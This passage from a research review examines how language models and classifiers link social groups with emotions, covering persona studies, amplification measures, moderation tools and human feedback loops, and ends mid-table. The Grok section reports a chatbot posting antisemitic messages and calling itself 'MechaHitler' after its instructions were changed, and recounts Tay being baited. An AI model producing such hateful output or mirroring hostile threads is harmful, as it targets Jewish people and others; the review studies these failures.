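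A third approach doesn't mention gender. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used more than 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their own mood. They counted how often classifiers labelled a negative post as positive, or the reverse. The error rate was significantly higher for men's posts in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and it was not significantly higher for women's posts in any of them. The language models they tested showed the same pattern.

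This can distort research that compares groups. Suppose men and women express an emotion equally often, but a classifier misses a share $e$ of women's posts and $e+\Delta$ of men's. The emotion will then seem more common among women by

$$\hat{k}=\frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)}-1$$

If a classifier missed 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's, for example, women would appear to express sadness about 11% more often than men. In the study, $\hat{k}$ was above 10% for almost half of the model-mood combinations and reached about 50%.

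Part of the cause may be that men express their emotions less clearly in writing, or that readers are worse at recognising men's emotions. Smirnov and colleagues also examined 1,001 event descriptions that people had labelled without knowing the writer's gender. They got 27.8% of the labels wrong for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. The classifiers' gender gap was among the smallest for posts tagged "angry" but among the largest for "furious". This only partly fits the stereotype of the angry man, which would suggest that classifiers recognise men's anger well.

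### Race and income

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* tested how gender, race and income combine. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word. Llama 3.1 405B then identified the emotion in each scenario, with a persona set by a phrase such as "As a woman, I think". Without a persona, it gave the exact word only 15.2% of the time, but chose the right one of six broad categories 87.1% of the time.

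When Llama answered as an Asian person, it labelled many sad, angry and fearful scenarios as shame. As a Hindu, it often chose guilt. As a Black person, it often mistook sadness for anger. When it answered as a low-income Black man, 76.2% of the scenarios it labelled as anger were meant to show anger, compared with 80.7% when it answered as a low-income white man.

Llama overused fear for low-income women. Only 47.6% of its fear labels were correct for a low-income white woman and 46.2% for a low-income Black woman, compared with 57.2% for a low-income white man and 56.5% for a high-income Black woman. Tests that vary only race or gender would miss this effect of income.

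The study's human participants made some of the same mistakes. The 16 Black participants were more likely to read fear as anger, and women were more likely to read anger as fear.

The design also leaves it unclear whose emotion the answer describes. A Black persona that answers "anger" might be angry about the scenario or might see anger in the person the scenario describes. The familiar stereotype is only about Black people's own anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to that stereotype. Emotion detectors wrongly found anger in African American English more than twice as often as in General American English.

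### Nationality

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, gave GPT-4o mini and three small open models personas from 110 countries, with 22 countries from each of five United Nations regions. The models again named the main emotion they would feel in the survey's events. They attributed shame more often to people from Asia-Pacific countries; fear, joy and disappointment to Africans; embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans; and frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans.

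Llama 3.2's explanations show how it used nationality. For a "heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", it gave shame as the emotion for a Chinese persona and cited Confucian values and harmony. For an Indian persona, it gave frustration and described heated discussions as common in India because of family expectations. For an American persona, it gave anxiety and mentioned only the relationship, not American culture.

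The association between Asia and shame probably exaggerates a real difference. Psychologists have found that shame helps to maintain social cohesion in collectivist societies such as China and India, while individualist societies such as Sweden and the United States emphasise personal guilt more. But the models extended this pattern to a region that also includes Saudi Arabia, and the pattern didn't help them much in predicting what individuals felt. When answering as a Chinese person and choosing from the survey's seven emotions, they chose shame for only 34% of the events in which Chinese participants had felt it.

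The association between Africa and fear or joy looks more like an invention. Kamruzzaman and colleagues present no evidence that Africans feel these emotions more often during such events, and the survey data they used included only two African countries, Malawi and Zambia. The same applies to the claim Llama generated about arguments in Indian homes.

When Kamruzzaman and colleagues added gender to the personas, the models attributed more anger and shame to men and more sadness and fear to women. But the accuracy figures for these combined personas look unreliable. Adding "male" raised accuracy for anger by exactly 0.05 in 15 of 16 countries, and adding "female" raised accuracy for fear by exactly 0.05 in all 16. Results from separate sets of answers would normally vary much more.

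The study also can't separate the effect of a persona from the effect of the events, because it tested each persona only on events from the same country. If accuracy is low for China, the model may portray Chinese people's feelings inaccurately, or the Chinese participants may have described events that are hard to interpret. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) separated the two effects in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*. They had six models label 350 events from each of 15 countries, answering for every event as a person from each of the 15 countries, which produced 472,500 answers.

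The writer's country mattered much more than the persona's. In GPT-4o, average accuracy ranged only from 0.72 to 0.75 across personas, but from 0.62 to 0.80 across writers' countries. Events from China were the hardest, and those from Austria and Malawi were the easiest. When the persona and the writer came from the same country, average accuracy was 0.74, the same as the average for all combinations. The Chinese persona was an exception, raising accuracy on Chinese events to 0.67.

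These results suggest that telling a model a person's nationality does little to help it identify what that person felt. They don't rule out national stereotypes, because two personas can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The difficulty with Chinese events could come from cultural differences in how people describe emotions, a shortage of Chinese experiences in training text, or the survey's translation into English.

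### Empathy between groups

People tend to empathise less with members of other groups than with their own. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested whether models reproduce this tendency. They assigned a model a persona and gave it a short account of an emotional event in another person's life. The model then rated the intensity of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the race, nationality or religion of both the persona and the person in the account, while keeping the 6,050 events the same.

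They averaged the ratings for each pair of identities, such as a white perceiver and a Black experiencer. They then standardised the averages by subtracting their overall mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If $z$ is a standardised average, the empathy gap is

$$\delta=\text{mean}\,z_{\text{same group}}-\text{mean}\,z_{\text{different groups}}$$

A positive gap means that the model predicts stronger emotions when the two people belong to the same group. These are the results for the simplest prompt:

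| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

All but two of these gaps were larger than almost any that the researchers got by shuffling the identities at random. The exceptions were the religion results for Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B.

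The figures are in standard deviations. For Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying them by the published standard deviations gives gaps of about 27 points out of 100 for race, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion, which are very large for identical events.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers presented the events. The original accounts are in the first person, so a model with a white persona had to read "I" as a Black person. When the researchers rewrote the accounts in the third person, the gap for race fell from about 27 points to 13, but the standardised gap barely changed (1.62) because the ratings also became less spread out. Stricter instructions to stay in character raised the standardised gap for nationality from 2.40 to almost 3.8.

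Hou and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely because it had the largest gaps. White perceivers gave the highest ratings overall and Black perceivers the lowest. Asian experiencers received the lowest ratings and Hispanic ones the highest, especially when the prompt used the word "Latina". Hou and colleagues suggest that this last result may reflect the stereotype that women are more emotional, but couldn't separate gender from ethnicity.

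Among nationalities, the average rating was lowest when a Palestinian perceiver rated an Israeli experiencer. A Ukrainian perceiver also gave low ratings to a Russian. The model had apparently learned about particular conflicts as well as a general preference for one's own group.

A low rating doesn't necessarily show hostility, since someone can dislike a person and still recognise that they are suffering. The gap was also much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Current models are newer than the ones tested and usually larger, so they may not have this gap.

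### Political groups

Persona studies usually compare a model's output with what a few people said they felt, but for political groups, researchers can use large amounts of the group's own writing. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets about COVID-19 and abortion by American liberals and conservatives with tweets on the same topics generated by 36 models.

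They used an emotion detector to measure 11 emotions in both sets of tweets. If $P$ is the distribution of emotions in the model's tweets and $Q$ is the distribution in a group's tweets, their similarity is

$$S=1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the training loss. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The researchers adjusted the distributions so that confusing joy with love counted as a smaller difference than confusing joy with anger.

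Nearly all the models were less similar to either group than liberals and conservatives were to each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. He and colleagues suggest that liberal posts were more common in the models' training text about COVID-19, while people had debated abortion for decades in many kinds of text.

Another possible explanation is that the models' writing was too cheerful. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model wrote with much less anger and disgust than people in either political group, and with much more optimism. Such writing would seem closer to whichever side wrote more positively, even if the model had no political leaning.

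The researchers then asked the models to write as a liberal or a conservative. On COVID-19, this brought 8 of 12 instruction-trained models closer to the group they were imitating, but all 12 remained closer to liberals than to conservatives, even when writing as conservatives. Writing as a conservative also made most of these models more similar to both groups, because it added negative emotions that the models' tweets had lacked.

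He and colleagues conclude that the models associate conservatives with negative emotions. But real tweets from both sides contained more anger than the tweets the models usually wrote, so the models' portrayal of conservatives was in some ways more realistic. The bias may lie as much in how cheerfully the models portray liberals. The study used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so newer models may have a different tone.

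### Comparing the groups

Most of these studies measure emotion attribution, and none directly measures emotion toward a group:

| Study | Main pattern | Relation measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Angry Men, Sad Women* | More anger and pride for men, more sadness and joy for women | Attribution to a persona |
| Herbert and colleagues | Almost no gender difference | Attribution to another person |
| Smirnov and colleagues | More errors on men's emotions | Attribution to a writer whose gender is not stated |
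| *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* | Anger for Black personas, shame for Asian ones | Attribution, though it is unclear to whom |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Shame for Asia-Pacific, fear and joy for Africa | Attribution to a persona |
| Turdubaeva and Lee | The writer's country matters more than the persona's | Attribution to a persona |
| Hou and colleagues | Stronger emotions within a group | Attribution to another person, which may reflect feeling toward the group |
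| He and colleagues | Less anger than in real tweets | Attribution, but only when the prompt names a political group |

In the persona studies, a group label often shifted a model's answers towards one emotion, whatever the event. Models associated men with anger, Asians with shame, and Buddhists with compassion. The association between Asians and shame is more convincing than most because it appeared in two studies with different models and events.

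All five models in the gender study linked anger with men and sadness with women, but national stereotypes varied more between models. For example, Llama 3.2 attributed frustration more to Latin Americans, while Mistral attributed it more to Eastern Europeans. This resembles the results for religion, where two generations of Llama described Hindus in nearly opposite ways.

A sentiment score would miss much of the gender bias, which mostly separates anger from sadness and pride from joy. It would be more likely to detect the political bias, in which optimism replaces anger and disgust.

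The larger differences mostly appeared when a model played a member of a group. In many real uses, though, the model reads about other people, as Herbert and colleagues tested, or responds to them. For race and nationality, the most useful new test would measure how a model describes other people's reactions to someone from the group. It would show whether models connect, say, Black men or immigrants with fear, as GPT-3's stories suggested it did with Muslims.

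## Do models amplify the emotions in their training text or only repeat them?

A model that had learned its training text perfectly would associate groups with emotions as unevenly as the text does. Bias amplification means that these associations are stronger in the model's output than in the text. If models only repeat an imbalance, researchers can predict it by counting words in the training text, but amplification could turn a slight imbalance into a large one in the output.

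### Output rate minus corpus rate

The usual measure comes from research on labelling photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, defined the bias of an activity $o$ toward a gender $g$ as

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that show someone of that gender doing the activity. Amplification is this score in a model's output minus the score in its training data. In the training photographs of cooking, 66% of the cooks were women. In new photographs, the trained system labelled 84% of the cooks as women, which is an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average across all activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities (45.75%) showed any amplification.

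For emotions, it is safer to compare two groups, because a model that writes more fearfully about everyone would raise the fear rate for Muslims without treating them differently. If $r$ is the rate of fear, amplification is the change in the gap between the groups:

$$A=\left(r_{\text{output}}^{\text{Muslim}}-r_{\text{output}}^{\text{Christian}}\right)-\left(r_{\text{text}}^{\text{Muslim}}-r_{\text{text}}^{\text{Christian}}\right)$$

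When the training text already links fear more with Muslims, a positive $A$ means the model amplifies that link, zero means it repeats it, and a negative value means it weakens or reverses it.

The subtraction is fair only if both rates describe the same thing:

- The contexts must match, since war reports contain more fear than wedding announcements, whoever they are about. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their new photographs resembled the training photographs.
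- The emotion measure must match, since a word list and a trained classifier can give different fear rates for the same text.
- The group terms must match. A corpus count for Muslims that includes "Taliban" is a poor baseline for prompts about "a Muslim woman".

The answer can also depend on the baseline. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models with a survey about who does various jobs and household tasks in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. When asked directly, the models roughly matched the survey. When they generated media content, they included more men, close to the 75% share that earlier research had found in film and television. The generated content therefore amplified the male skew relative to the survey but only repeated it relative to film and television.

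### Choosing likely words

A model can match the frequencies in its text exactly and still produce more uneven output, because its probabilities don't fully determine what it writes. Suppose that after "The Muslim man made her feel", a model gives fear a probability of 0.6 and joy 0.4. If the program picks words at those rates, 60% of the continuations will express fear. But developers often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

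$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

$p_i$ is the original probability of option $i$ and $q_i$ is the adjusted one. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probability of fear becomes $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or 0.69. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of fear approaches 1.0, which is the same as always taking the top word. Temperatures above 1 lower the probability of fear, to 0.55 at $T=2$.

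The effect on the gap between two groups depends on where each one starts:

| Original probability of fear | Gap at $T=1$ | Gap at $T=0.5$ | Gap with the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim 0.6, Christian 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Muslim 0.9, Christian 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

In the second row, taking the top word hides the bias, because the model now expresses fear about both groups every time.

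With more than two emotions, lowering the temperature can weaken a group's link to fear but strengthen it relative to another group's. If a model's probabilities equalled the emotion shares in the C4 sample, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce fear from 23.1% to 17.3% for Muslims and from 9.3% to 1.7% for Christians, because joy is the most common emotion for both. The gap would grow only from 13.8 to 15.6 percentage points, but the ratio would rise from about 2.5 to 10.

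In practice, the effect may be small. Thaler and colleagues generated text about occupations with four settings, including temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7. The setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the texts were about women. This is unsurprising, since a temperature of 0.7 would raise a probability of 0.6 only to 0.64. Their analysis could also miss some amplification, because if a lower temperature made nurses more often female and builders more often male, the two changes would partly cancel out.

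### Forced labels and uninformative sentences

An emotion detector can amplify an imbalance by turning its probabilities into a single label, as the detectors of Kadan and colleagues do. If a detector gave fear a probability of 0.55 and joy 0.45 in every sentence about Muslims, and the reverse in the same sentences about Christians, the average probability of fear would differ by 10 percentage points. The share of sentences labelled fear would differ by 100 points, because the detector would label every sentence about Muslims fear and every sentence about Christians joy.

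Training for accuracy encourages amplification. If 60% of a group's unclear sentences express fear and the rest express joy, a detector that always predicts fear is right 60% of the time. A detector that labels a random 60% of the sentences as fear and the rest as joy matches the frequencies, but is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about simple classifiers, which can learn to always predict the majority label.

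A model also relies more on the group term when the rest of the sentence gives few clues about emotion. Suppose a model assigns fear a probability of 0.60 when a sentence mentions Muslims and 0.40 when it mentions Christians, with no other clues. If the sentence also mentions a wedding, and weddings are 20 times as common in joyful sentences as in fearful ones, the probabilities fall to 0.07 and 0.03, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 4.

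Many sentences in ordinary text contain details like a wedding, but many test prompts don't. A bare prompt can therefore produce a larger gap than the average sentence in the corpus, even if the model has learned every frequency correctly. This explanation fits Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that gender gaps tended to be larger in sentences without an emotion word.

This effect is a mismatch of contexts, not amplification. But real amplification occurs when a model fails to interpret details in its input and so relies on the group term too often.

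### The audit of ClinicalBERT

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) concludes that ClinicalBERT's bias came mostly from the model and not from its training text. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on notes from an American hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and hid one word in each for the model to predict. One sentence described how a patient "appeared" during the morning shift.

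Soetan compared each predicted probability with the one for a white man, then checked whether the difference went in the same direction as the difference in how often the word appeared in notes about the two racial groups. Of 32 statistically significant differences in probability, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction. These included 12 of the 15 differences for Black patients, six of the eight for Hispanic patients and three of the nine for Asian patients. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in those about white patients (15.38 versus 7.75 times per 10,000 tokens), but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

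Soetan counts each result that contradicts the corpus as amplification, but under Zhao and colleagues' definition it is a reversal, because the model hasn't strengthened the link found in the corpus. Any amplification would be among the 11 results that agreed with the corpus, but Soetan compared only their direction, not their size.

Many of the contradictions could also be measurement error, because the published rates seem to be based on few occurrences of each word. The rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of 4.17, and those for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76, which suggests that each of these units represents one occurrence. The rates for Black patients fit the same pattern with a smaller unit. If each unit is one occurrence, "agitated", the tested word closest to an emotion, appeared six times in the notes about Black patients, once for Hispanic patients and never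 for Asian patients.

Of the results Soetan lists individually, 13 contradict the corpus. Seven of these would disappear if the word had occurred once more or once less in the group's notes. The result for "refused" and Black women is more robust because it is based on about 20 occurrences.

If the model's associations were unrelated to the corpus, about half would contradict it by chance. With 32 independent results, 21 or more contradictions would occur about one time in 18. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the model systematically reverses its training text.

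The comparison also involves different contexts. Soetan identified patients' race from separate hospital records, but ClinicalBERT was trained on the notes without those records. It could learn to connect "refused" with Black patients from the notes only if they mentioned race or gave some clue to it. Soetan acknowledges that explicit descriptions like the inserted ones may be rare in the notes, and that the corpus figures are overall word frequencies that ignore context. ClinicalBERT also started from a model trained on other text, so it may have inherited associations that contradict the hospital notes.

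### Evidence for inheritance

Research on images and captions shows a much closer match between data and models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They used classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the images, then calculated how often the images for words such as "sailor" and "client" showed women.

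They compared these figures with the gender bias of CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In a linear fit, the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias across words, depending on the test images, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60% to 70%. The CLIP models learned from LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger dataset that the researchers expected to be similar.

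This is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, but it doesn't rule out amplification. If a model doubled every imbalance, a straight line would still fit perfectly. The important number is the slope $b$ in

$$\text{model bias}=a+b\times\text{data bias}$$

When both biases are measured in the same units as differences from an equal split, $a=0$ and $b=1$ mean repetition, and a slope above 1 means amplification. The CLIP results can't distinguish the two, because the data figures are percentages of women and the model figures are differences in cosine similarity. The correlation between word pairs and stereotypes in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* can't either, because it uses only the rank order of the values.

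The unexplained 30% to 40% isn't necessarily amplification either, since some may come from indirect links between words or from measurement error. Fitting a curve instead of a line explained only one to three percentage points more. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with images of people who weren't white. Girrbach and colleagues also found that 40% of the non-neutral captions for people who looked Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any group. But they tested only whether gender bias passed into the models, not whether sentiment did.

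In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly 131 CLIP models associated groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The training dataset predicted these associations best, and the models' design mattered little. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias, especially when a neural network did the filtering. A model could therefore amplify the bias of the unfiltered web while only repeating the bias in its training data.

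### Unlike prompts and captions

Even a comparison in the same units can mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with training images for 62 occupations. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images, amplification for an occupation is

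$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

In their example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 points. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't mention gender, while many training captions did. Among training images whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated images.

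The reason is that people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively more like the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
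| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| The same, for captions without gender words | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 figure is partly a result of the design, because many captions specified which gender to show. The 2.05 figure is more informative and suggests that the model learned the frequencies in its data quite accurately, although a small amplification remained.

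People who ask for pictures of engineers still get a smaller share of women than the training images contain. With the correction, most of this difference is attributed to how people write captions and prompts, and little of it to how the model learns.

The same problem probably affects religion, so a fair baseline for "The Muslim man sat down beside her" would be sentences that also mention a man's religion in passing.

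Thaler and colleagues found amplification in a language model, which may have the same cause. They measured how far women's share of each occupation was from 50% and averaged the results. The average was 25 points in the training text and 35 in the pretrained OLMo 7B's output, equivalent to a shift from a 75–25 split to an 85–15 split. But the model was given neutral openings, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", while the training text figure came from every sampled sentence that named the occupation, including any about a "female engineer". They also counted gendered words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarded texts that mentioned both genders. The method could therefore account for some or all of the 10-point rise.

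After post-training, the average fell to 21 points in one version and 25 in another. The second figure equals that of the training text, but the imbalance was often in the opposite direction, because this version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

### Specific emotions

No published study appears to have made a like-for-like comparison between a large language model and its training text to measure whether the model amplifies the link between a social group and a specific emotion. The evidence on gender bias suggests that models inherit most of their bias from the training text, and that they appear to amplify it less when the comparison is like-for-like. It is unknown whether this also holds for fear of Muslims or anger attributed to Black people.

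In the closest study of text, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models and gave them the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people of different ethnicities. They then compared the sentiment of the models' continuations with that of the original text. Wikipedia's texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans had the highest negative share of any ethnic group (12.6%), and most models reduced it. But texts about Asian Americans had the highest positive share (44.3%), and models trained on general web text mostly kept or increased it. The baseline was Wikipedia, however, not the text that each model had learned from.

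Other studies measure specific emotions but don't compare groups. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when language models edited people's essays, positive language rose by 37% to 54%, while human editors typically changed each emotion by less than 5%. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences in anger between people's social media posts and the text models wrote in response. Models can evidently change the overall level of an emotion, so a test of amplification needs to compare the gap between groups.

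Kadan and colleagues report figures for four emotions in both training text and predictions, but they didn't subtract one from the other. The table shows this subtraction for fear, using the gap between Muslims and Christians in percentage points. The label gaps come from the counts worked out earlier for the 104 test sentences, and the differences are calculated before rounding.

| Detector and corpus | Gap in corpus | Gap in labels | Difference |
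|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 7.2 | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| BERT, BookCorpus | 6.8 | 8.7 | +1.9 |
| GPT-2, WebText sample | 19.3 | 8.7 | −10.7 |
| T5, C4 sample | 13.8 | 12.5 | −1.3 |

All three detectors weakened the link between Muslims and fear compared with the labelled tweets they were partly trained on, in which the gap was 25.3 points. If those tweets are left out of the comparison, BERT appears to have slightly amplified the link and GPT-2 to have roughly halved it.

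None of these differences fairly measures amplification, because the corpus counts and the test sentences use different contexts, emotion measures and group terms. The differences for BERT and T5 also amount to at most two sentences out of 104.

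## How does the bias reach people, and does it return to the training text?

A biased association affects people only when someone uses a model's output. People may read what a chatbot writes, or a company may use a model to score what they write themselves. They rarely see the score, only its result, such as a deleted post.

### Tools that score text

Google's sentiment analyser, released in 2016, scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that the analyser rated "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. According to Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017), "I'm straight" scored 0 and "I'm gay" −0.2. None of these sentences expresses a feeling about anyone. Google apologised and promised to correct the problem.

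Those were a few sentences that journalists picked. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues systematically tested five commercial services that detect hateful posts, using more than five million queries (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). One set of texts about Jews contained 200 toxic and 200 harmless examples. Google's moderation tool labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service separated the two kinds of text far better, so errors on this scale are avoidable.

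Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. This is another case of emotion co-occurrence, because these words appear in a great deal of hateful text. They are a useful clue but can mislead a tool that relies on them, which may mistake a Jewish person's complaint about antisemitism for hate speech and remove it.

The same tool may miss hostility in coded language. On one partly machine-written collection, Google's Perspective API missed 75.4% of toxic texts, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of harmless ones.

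Platforms are now replacing such services with language models that follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of these newer systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted groups sometimes use these slurs with pride or affection, so a moderator has to distinguish those uses from contemptuous ones. At least five people from the relevant group had judged each post.

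The researchers measured agreement with those judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every affectionate or proud use as harmful, along with nearly all the hostile uses. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so this result mainly shows that it is unsuitable for the task. The low scores for the n-word are better evidence of unequal treatment, though they come from only 100 posts and from models such as GPT-4o that are no longer current.

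Language models can also be quicker to call a comment hateful depending on whom it targets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adjusted for how hateful each comment was and how strict each model was overall, and found that the models consistently had a lower threshold for comments aimed at certain groups. This could protect those groups from abuse or lead to the removal of more of their members' own posts about it.

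### Hostile context and the Grok incident

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic messages. It criticised Hollywood's "Jewish executives", expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*.

xAI traced the posts to an update that had added old code, including instructions to the chatbot. The company varied the instructions to find which lines caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduces its explanation, which blames three of them:

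- Grok should be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also quotes the company as saying the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

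Pretraining changes a model's parameters, whereas instructions and threads change only the context it responds to. A model may be very unlikely to give a hateful reply after a neutral question, but likely to give one after ten hateful posts and an instruction to match their tone. Grok's messages are therefore poor evidence of the emotions it connects with Jews by default. A matched-pair test with a bare prompt would miss this problem, because it contains no hostile thread to imitate.

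xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. That is only partly convincing, since a model can't repeat antisemitic memes fluently unless it has learned them or finds them in its context. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that training and the material Grok gathers probably both contributed. Czopek also points to a public instruction from a few days earlier, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It is not among the three lines that xAI blamed.

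Researchers could separate the routes by asking the same questions with and without the hostile thread, and with and without the instructions. Hostility that appeared only when both were present would come from their combination. If the model still treated Jews and Christians differently without either, that difference would come from training.

The problem is older than Grok. In 2016, users took less than a day to bait Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

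### What one news article does to a reader

Most biased text is far less extreme than Grok's. *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News* (Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler, 2026) tested whether ordinary emotional framing affects readers. Each of 2,139 people in Germany was given one of 638 real news articles that mentioned either Turks or Greeks, then answered questions about that group.

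A program had scored each article by whether the words around the group's name suggested admiration, such as "successful", or fear, such as "crime". Nearer words counted for more, with the weight halving every 23 words. Like the counts of training text, the score measures emotion co-occurrence.

The table shows how each outcome changed when an article's score moved one point towards admiration:

| Outcome | Scale | Change | 89% interval |
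|---|---|---|---|
| Negative traits ascribed to the group | 1–101 | −0.67 | −1.34 to −0.08 |
| Positive feeling toward the group | 1–101 | 0.32 | −0.59 to 1.20 |
| Admiration toward the group | 1–7 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Fear toward the group | 1–7 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.01 |
| Reluctance to approach the group | 1–7 | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.02 |
| Implicit bias, from reaction times | No fixed ends | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.09 |

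After reading an article that linked a group more with admiration, readers attributed slightly better traits to the group and may have admired it slightly more. Their fear of the group did not measurably change.

Even the clearest effect is tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that anything below 0.1 was too small to matter, but they still call the effect nontrivial because only 1.8% of the estimate fell within the negligible range. That percentage fits a cutoff of 0.1 points on the 101-point scale, whereas 0.1 standard deviations would be about 2.2 points. Two articles whose scores differ by several points could still produce a larger difference. For comparison, participants rated Greeks about 11 points more favourably than Turks after allowing for the article's score.

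Chance is also a possible explanation. If the articles had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, there would be roughly a 50% chance that at least one 89% interval excluded zero. However, five of the six changes went in the direction Müller and colleagues predicted.

The experiment used journalism, not text from a language model, and each person read only one article. People who use a chatbot every day may see the same association hundreds of times.

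### Learning from a biased system

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments in which repetition mattered. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

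Another 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Before this stage, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's response to the same faces, so they had absorbed its bias and weren't simply copying its answers.

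People who saw other people's answers showed no significant drift. Both the content and the label mattered:

| Whose answers people saw | What the researchers called them | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's | AI | 61.4% |
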